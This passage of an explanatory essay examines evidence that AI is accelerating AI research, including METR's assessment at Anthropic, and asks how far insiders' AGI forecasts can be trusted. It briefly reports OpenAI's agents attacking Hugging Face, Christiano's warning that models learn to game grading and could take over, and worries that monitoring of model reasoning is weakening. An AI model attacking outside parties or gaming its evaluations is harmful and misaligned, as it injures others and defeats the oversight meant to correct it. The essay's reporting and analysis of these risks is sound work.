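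The efficiency of the best models, or how quickly they reach a good result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

AI systems are also still worse than the experts at judging whether a result reflects real improvement or chance. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it could easily have mistaken luck for progress.

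### The pace at Anthropic

Outsiders have also tried to measure whether a whole company is getting faster. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was producing about eight times as much code as before. Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what this implies, though some of his colleagues disagree with him. Coding may have become at least 23 times as fast, with the extra code adding little because other work holds research back, or the speed-up may be smaller and the extra code more valuable. Both explanations fit the eightfold increase, so it can't show how much faster the research is going.

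METR then got access to much better data. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal figures on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November and alarmed many people who follow the field.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

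The estimate depends on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The finding also covers only well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this limit from its opening summary.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

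Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed that analysis too.

Anthropic's own figures also suggest this. In a document it published in August, the company said that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of research speed caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible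 that the models Anthropic had in July were already past the company's early warning threshold.

### From faster progress to faster discovery

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. She notes that models improve through both better algorithms and more computing power. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, triple their usual amount. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, she uses a range of two to three times.

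Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power, so the two matter equally. Tripling the pace with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, so she guesses that AI now multiplies labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put the multiplier at about 12.

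The same formula gives rough estimates for the other findings. If an agent's workday at OpenAI were worth as much as a person's, total labour would be 4.1 times as large and the pace would double. If Opus 5.5 chose all the experiments at a laboratory and was 2.3 times as efficient as the people it replaced, the pace would rise by about half.

The next table applies these figures to the waiting-time model, starting from one breakthrough every three years. The waits are medians, in years.

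| Finding | Rate of breakthroughs | One | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves known methods but finds no breakthroughs | Unchanged | 2.1 | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 times | 1.5 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
| TasteVal's efficiency gain | 1.5 times | 1.4 | 3.4 | 9.3 |
| METR's main estimate, or OpenAI's agent-workdays | 2 times | 1.0 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| Cotra's upper figure for algorithms | 3 times | 0.7 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
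| Twice the old rate now, doubling every year | 2 times and rising | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

At twice the old rate, two breakthroughs would take until about mid-2029, close to the date Hassabis gave in October. The last row is only an illustration of a compounding speed-up. There, needing five breakthroughs instead of one adds less than two years to the wait, compared with 12 years at the old rate.

Every row except the first assumes that breakthroughs speed up as much as the work that OpenAI, METR and TasteVal measured. None of the three has shown that they do.

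### The people who changed their minds

METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with her calculations, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year. Cotra called the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

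Mowshowitz changed his view only slightly, because people at the laboratories had been giving the same warning for some time. He thinks outsiders missed the acceleration partly because they could see only released models. Including Anthropic's internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

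Two weeks after the report, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) covered experts who thought superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027. The same month, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. He was not estimating how many breakthroughs remain, but AI could hardly take over by the end of 2029 if it still lacked abilities that would take a decade to discover.

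Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model, using Kokotajlo's settings from August. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of it before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skills they did not measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as fast.

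### Has AI made a breakthrough yet?

There is no published case of an AI system originating an advance in AI on the scale of the transformer or AlphaGo, Hassabis's two yardsticks. The mathematical proofs of 2026 answered questions that people had posed, and none changed how developers build AI.

To search directly for new ideas in TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the final submissions into four classes. A "tuned" submission follows an existing recipe, a "composed" one combines published parts in a new way, a "modified" one changes the structure of a part, and an "invented" one contains a part not found in the literature. None of the 540 was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts, including failed ones.

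The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. A problem that someone can work on with one GPU for 40 hours probably doesn't require a new kind of network, so the test can't show that models are worse than people at inventing one.

A breakthrough may not require an invention. AlphaGo was a new combination of existing methods, so it might count as composed. Models already combine existing methods on a small scale, and modified submissions, which were very rare in older models, have become more common since GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems may therefore meet Hassabis's AlphaGo yardstick sooner than his transformer one, though finding a combination that matters to the whole field is much harder than finding one that improves a score.

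An AI system may also have made a breakthrough that hasn't been published. Its laboratory would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret, and Anthropic's cuts to METR's report show how much the company withholds.

### What could slow automated research down

Computing power is the most obvious limit. A laboratory can run thousands of copies of a model to think of experiments, but each experiment still needs GPUs. In Cotra's formula, a hundredfold increase in labour with no extra computing power makes discovery only ten times as fast. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as others disappear. The shortage matters most for ideas whose advantage appears only at scale.

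Models can partly compensate by choosing experiments better. Jaffe and Sherburn describe an economic analysis by Cunningham and colleagues of when AI could keep algorithmic progress going by itself. In the analysis's basic version, this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research effort by about 15%, but the actual figure seems to be about 9%. Adding TasteVal's gains would make progress self-sustaining under most of the analysis's assumptions, but only in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the research budget still goes to human researchers and more than about 30% goes to experiments, progress is not self-sustaining under any of the assumptions.

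Improving a known method also differs from finding a new one. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the models' progress mostly to better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of existing techniques. Gundlach and colleagues traced 88% of algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 to two big ideas. If AI had doubled the pace of everything else in those years, total progress would have risen by only 12%. But METR measured nearly a doubling of overall progress at Anthropic, which suggests that smaller improvements now add up to much more than they did then, or that AI is contributing to large ones.

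Models have little to learn from when ideas take a long time to test. In TasteVal, scoring a submission usually takes less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of Anthropic's Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' standard to 0.54 times. Four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Choosing a research direction is even harder, because the result may take years to appear. Four breakthroughs since 2012 are far too few examples for ordinary reinforcement learning. A model might learn to choose directions from the many smaller projects that researchers finish each year, but nobody has shown that this skill carries over to large projects.

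Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Deliberate delay

Laboratories could also choose to go more slowly. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, according to Brinsa. The same month, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies agreed on shared safety standards. Kahn reported that Pachocki argued no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki also expects progress to depend increasingly on whether developers can trust their monitoring. Developers check a model partly by reading its written reasoning, and he says this check is becoming less reliable.

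OpenAI has already tried a limited slowdown. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August it placed further security restrictions on Astra. Over the following week, Astra-class models used 59% less computing power in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving computing power to other models. The restrictions therefore delayed Astra but left the total amount of this work almost unchanged.

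A complete halt to research would delay every forecast date by the length of the halt, so a two-week halt would hardly change a forecast measured in years. A lasting agreement to slow research could matter much more. If AI has doubled the rate of breakthroughs and laboratories agreed to return to the old rate, every median wait would double.

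## How much weight do insiders' estimates deserve?

People inside a laboratory use new models before release, see how training runs turn out and know which experiments failed. Knowing about the failures helps them estimate how many breakthroughs remain. Researchers seldom publish failures, so an outsider who reads about a promising method for continual learning can't tell whether several laboratories have already tried it and given up.

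Insiders also need money, staff and attention. They share many assumptions, and they often use terms too loose for anyone to prove them wrong.

### What insiders can see

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came closest to testing whether inside knowledge would change a careful outsider's mind, and the company's internal data did change the team's view. METR had little financial reason to agree with Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models during the work.

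The findings also surprised people who forecast AI progress full time. Kokotajlo's group had updated its model less than three months earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that METR's findings imply AI now progresses about 1.7 times as fast as before. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model's probability of such a speed-up by November was below 4%.

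Access does not guarantee understanding, however. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. Staff are not reliable judges of how much AI helps them, either. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey about using a model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and questions, and thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

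Inside knowledge also helps with a forecast for next year but very little with one for 2035, because someone who tries a model six months before its release is about six months ahead of the public. The exception would be an insider who already has the missing idea, as Sutskever may.

### Do their positions follow their interests?

| Speaker | Stake at the time | Position | Does it suit the stake? |
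|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, November 2025 | Ran a company that had raised $3 billion to pursue a new approach | Scaling the current recipe is not enough | Yes |
| Altman and Brockman, 2026 | Led OpenAI, which had committed heavily to scale | No big breakthrough needed | Yes |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Led Anthropic, which sells current models | Probably no large breakthrough needed | Yes |
| Hassabis, April 2026 | Led Google DeepMind, which invests in both scale and new ideas | Even odds | Hard to say |
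| Karpathy, October 2025 | Worked outside the large laboratories | About a decade of work | No obvious stake |
| LeCun, January 2025 | Worked at Meta, which was building language models | A new type of system will replace current ones | No |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Works at Google DeepMind | Median of 2040 for full automation | No |

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all hold views that suit their investors. But people also start companies to pursue what they already believe. LeCun predicted the end of the current approach while he still worked at Meta, and only later founded a company based on that view. Karpathy also changed his mind about coding agents before he joined Anthropic. He described the change in January 2026 and joined in May. Sutskever had already founded his company when he said that pretraining would end, so it's unclear whether the belief or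 the company came first.

Critics can easily invent a motive for an insider's estimate, as the case of Hassabis shows. Google benefits if AGI needs new ideas, because it has many strong researchers, but it also benefits if AGI only needs scale, because it has its own chips and data centres. A critic could therefore have attributed either answer from Hassabis to self-interest.

Erdil is a more useful exception. In the November conversation Patel recorded, he gave a chance of around 20% that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now works at a research group, put the chance above 50%. If working at a laboratory were enough to produce early dates, Erdil would have given the higher estimate.

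A company can also have a reason to play down its progress. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled its research speed, which put the company below a warning threshold in its own safety policy. Brinsa reports that in a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below double and called it plausible that the true figure was more than double. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but it expressed much less uncertainty than the private version.

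By early November, Anthropic was saying that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra found the phrase in Anthropic's S-1, which a company files with the American regulator before it sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over misleading statements in an S-1, so it deserves more trust than a remark on a podcast, though investors also like to hear about rapid progress.

### Why a motive does not make a claim false

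A motive to make a claim weakens the claim as evidence, but it does not make the opposite more likely. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is near. A chief executive who is raising money might say so 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false. Hearing the claim should then raise the outsider's estimate only to 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7). Someone with nothing to gain might say so 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, and hearing the claim from them should raise the estimate to 80%.

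An insider's statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the insider's interests. If this chief executive instead declined to say that AGI was near, the outsider's estimate should fall from 50% to 33% (0.1 ÷ 0.3). By this reasoning, LeCun's doubts about language models were stronger evidence while he worked at Meta than they are now that he runs a competitor.

An insider's judgement and incentives matter more for a bare estimate than for an argument. Amodei's claim that reinforcement learning improves predictably is true or false regardless of what Anthropic earns from it, and other researchers can check it if they have enough data and computing power. His hunch about a date gives them much less to check.

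Even honest insiders are likely to make the same mistakes, because they work in the same small field and share assumptions. If the errors of six equally good forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as reliable as that of about 1.7 independent forecasters (6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.5)). A majority among the insiders is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

### Predictions that nobody can check

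Altman's reference to medium-sized breakthroughs and Brockman's "spiritual concept" of AGI could fit almost any outcome. Sutskever gave a 15-year range but no date by which current methods should stop yielding progress. A speaker loses little if such statements turn out to be wrong.

Anthropic has taken more of a risk by predicting AGI, or what it calls powerful AI, by early 2027, which is now only months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* works out a version of this prediction that is precise enough to test, and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. The author still gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had included intermediate steps that people could check sooner.

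### How insiders' forecasts have done

Todd compared forecasts from several groups with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, as did the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests correcting for this, since what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18.

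Many of the other forecasts come from LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that Todd joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd, higher than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd, well above average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
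| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

These results are a good reason to take insiders more seriously than outsiders did in 2025. But most of the measures are test scores and sales, where AI has done particularly well. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Altman expected agents to change what companies produce in 2025, but nobody has yet seen a large effect.

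Accuracy in forecasting a few months ahead is also weak evidence of accuracy over ten years. If Todd's correction applied to longer forecasts, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, or any time from late 2028 to late 2035. Nobody has tested whether the correction applies, because the dates in the long forecasts haven't arrived yet.

### What wider groups of researchers expect

The survey sceptics cite most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

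The question covered every current approach, not just language models, and was not about when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 after one more breakthrough could have given the same answer as someone who never expects it. Sutskever would agree with the majority, as Hassabis would have in December 2025. Even Altman might, if his medium-sized breakthroughs count as more than scaling.

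AAAI (2025) received answers from 475 people. About 20% were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. A little over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. If the questions on AGI attracted a share somewhere in that range, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people, though news reports usually present it as a share of all 475.

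People who choose a topic may also hold stronger views about it. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the AAAI study, Brooks warns about this bias in his own results. Only 36% of respondents answered his questions. Of those, 79% disagreed that public perception of AI matched reality, and nearly three quarters thought hype was driving the direction of research. University researchers also have a stake in this, since hype about one method can draw money and students away from others.

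The AAAI study appeared in March 2025, when reasoning models were about six months old, and its section on reasoning now looks dated. Almost 62% of those who answered thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they follow explicit rules of logic. Language models have since proved famous conjectures, although they use symbolic proof checkers.

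Other large surveys are just as old. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 machine-learning researchers, who gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 25% chance of arriving by the early 2030s and 50% by 2047. Another survey, in December 2024, asked when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences took part, and according to Todd their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and two months later it proved the Riemann hypothesis.

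The researchers were therefore wrong by 28 years. Insiders and their admirers can't claim to have done much better on this question, since few people foresaw it. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did predict it in July 2025, but Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

All these surveys, and the LEAP forecasts in Todd's comparison, predate the proofs of autumn 2026 and METR's findings at Anthropic, so they don't show what researchers believe now. They are still useful for judging how well researchers predict AI.

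### How far the dates have moved

| Forecaster | Milestone | Dates given | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | AGI | 2028–2030 (January 2025); 2030–2035 (December 2025); 2028–2029 (October 2026) | Later, then earlier |
| Amodei | Powerful AI | Possibly 2026 (in 2024); even odds of 2027–2029 (February 2026) | Later |
| Chollet | AGI | About ten years away, then about five (2025) | Earlier |
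| Kokotajlo | Automated programming | Late 2029 (December 2025); mid-2028 (April 2026) | Earlier |
| Kokotajlo | Automated AI research | Even odds before 2029 (August 2026); probably 2027 (November 2026) | Earlier |
| Karpathy | AGI | About 2035 (October 2025) | No new date |
| Sutskever | AI that learns like a person | 2030–2045 (November 2025) | No new date |

Kokotajlo's forecasts are the easiest to follow because he publishes them regularly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a world in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. If someone gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first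 passes 50%.

In January 2026, Kokotajlo's group was expecting slower progress, with AI coding autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence arriving in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo wrote that events were going "somewhat slower" than in the AI 2027 scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%.

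Kokotajlo's current view is close to the original scenario. On 10 November, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues all wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Two weeks later, Kokotajlo told Patel that AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

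Newspapers have had trouble keeping up with revised forecasts. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) presented Kokotajlo's January revision as news in October 2026, after he had already moved to earlier dates. It also called 2027 his original median, which made the January change look larger than it was.

### Learning or poor calibration?

Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, but they should not be able to predict which way. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance today and fully expects to say 70% next year should say 70% now. A long series of revisions in one direction can therefore mean that a forecaster keeps reacting too slowly.

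A forecaster who does everything right can still revise an estimate in the same direction most of the time. Suppose someone gives a discovery a 10% chance. Over the next year, there is a 90% chance of no news, which would lower the estimate to 5%, and a 10% chance of a promising result, which would raise it to 55%. The expected estimate is still 10%, but it falls nine times out of ten. Forecast dates for AGI could behave similarly, slipping a little later in quiet periods and moving much earlier after a surprise.

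The insiders and Kokotajlo haven't made a long run of forecast revisions in one direction. Hassabis and Kokotajlo moved their dates later before moving them earlier, and Amodei's date has moved later. Kokotajlo moved his dates earlier three times in 2026, but if each direction were equally likely, three revisions in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time.

The size of the November revision is stronger evidence of a mistake. Events that a forecaster gives less than a 4% chance should happen less than once in 25 times. Lifland and colleagues accept that their model was wrong and have begun to look for the reason, but they have not reached a firm conclusion.

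Todd distinguishes what he learned from what he got wrong in his forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He counts his move to the faster trend, once it had continued, as learning. But he had also misread how test scores grow, an error he could have avoided from the start. On the curve he was following, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

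In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks many of November's revisions corrected earlier failures of this kind. He asks why people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. A reasonable answer is that company statements are weak evidence when so much money depends on them, so a careful outsider should react little to them and much more to confirmation from METR. This excuses people who waited for METR, but not those who dismissed the companies' statements as false.

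Some of the new dates may also have moved too far. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true pace were only 1.3 times its old pace, and Lifland and colleagues say Anthropic's report influenced their forecasts most. Several of their other calculations also start from Anthropic's figures, including staff estimates of how much AI helps. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and notes that small differences in the rate of acceleration can change the date dramatically.

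Nobody can judge most insiders' calibration this closely, because they give ranges without probabilities and rarely return to their old forecasts. The AAAI study asked whether researchers should build a public collection of predictions about AI and check them regularly for accuracy. According to Brooks, a majority of those who answered were in favour.
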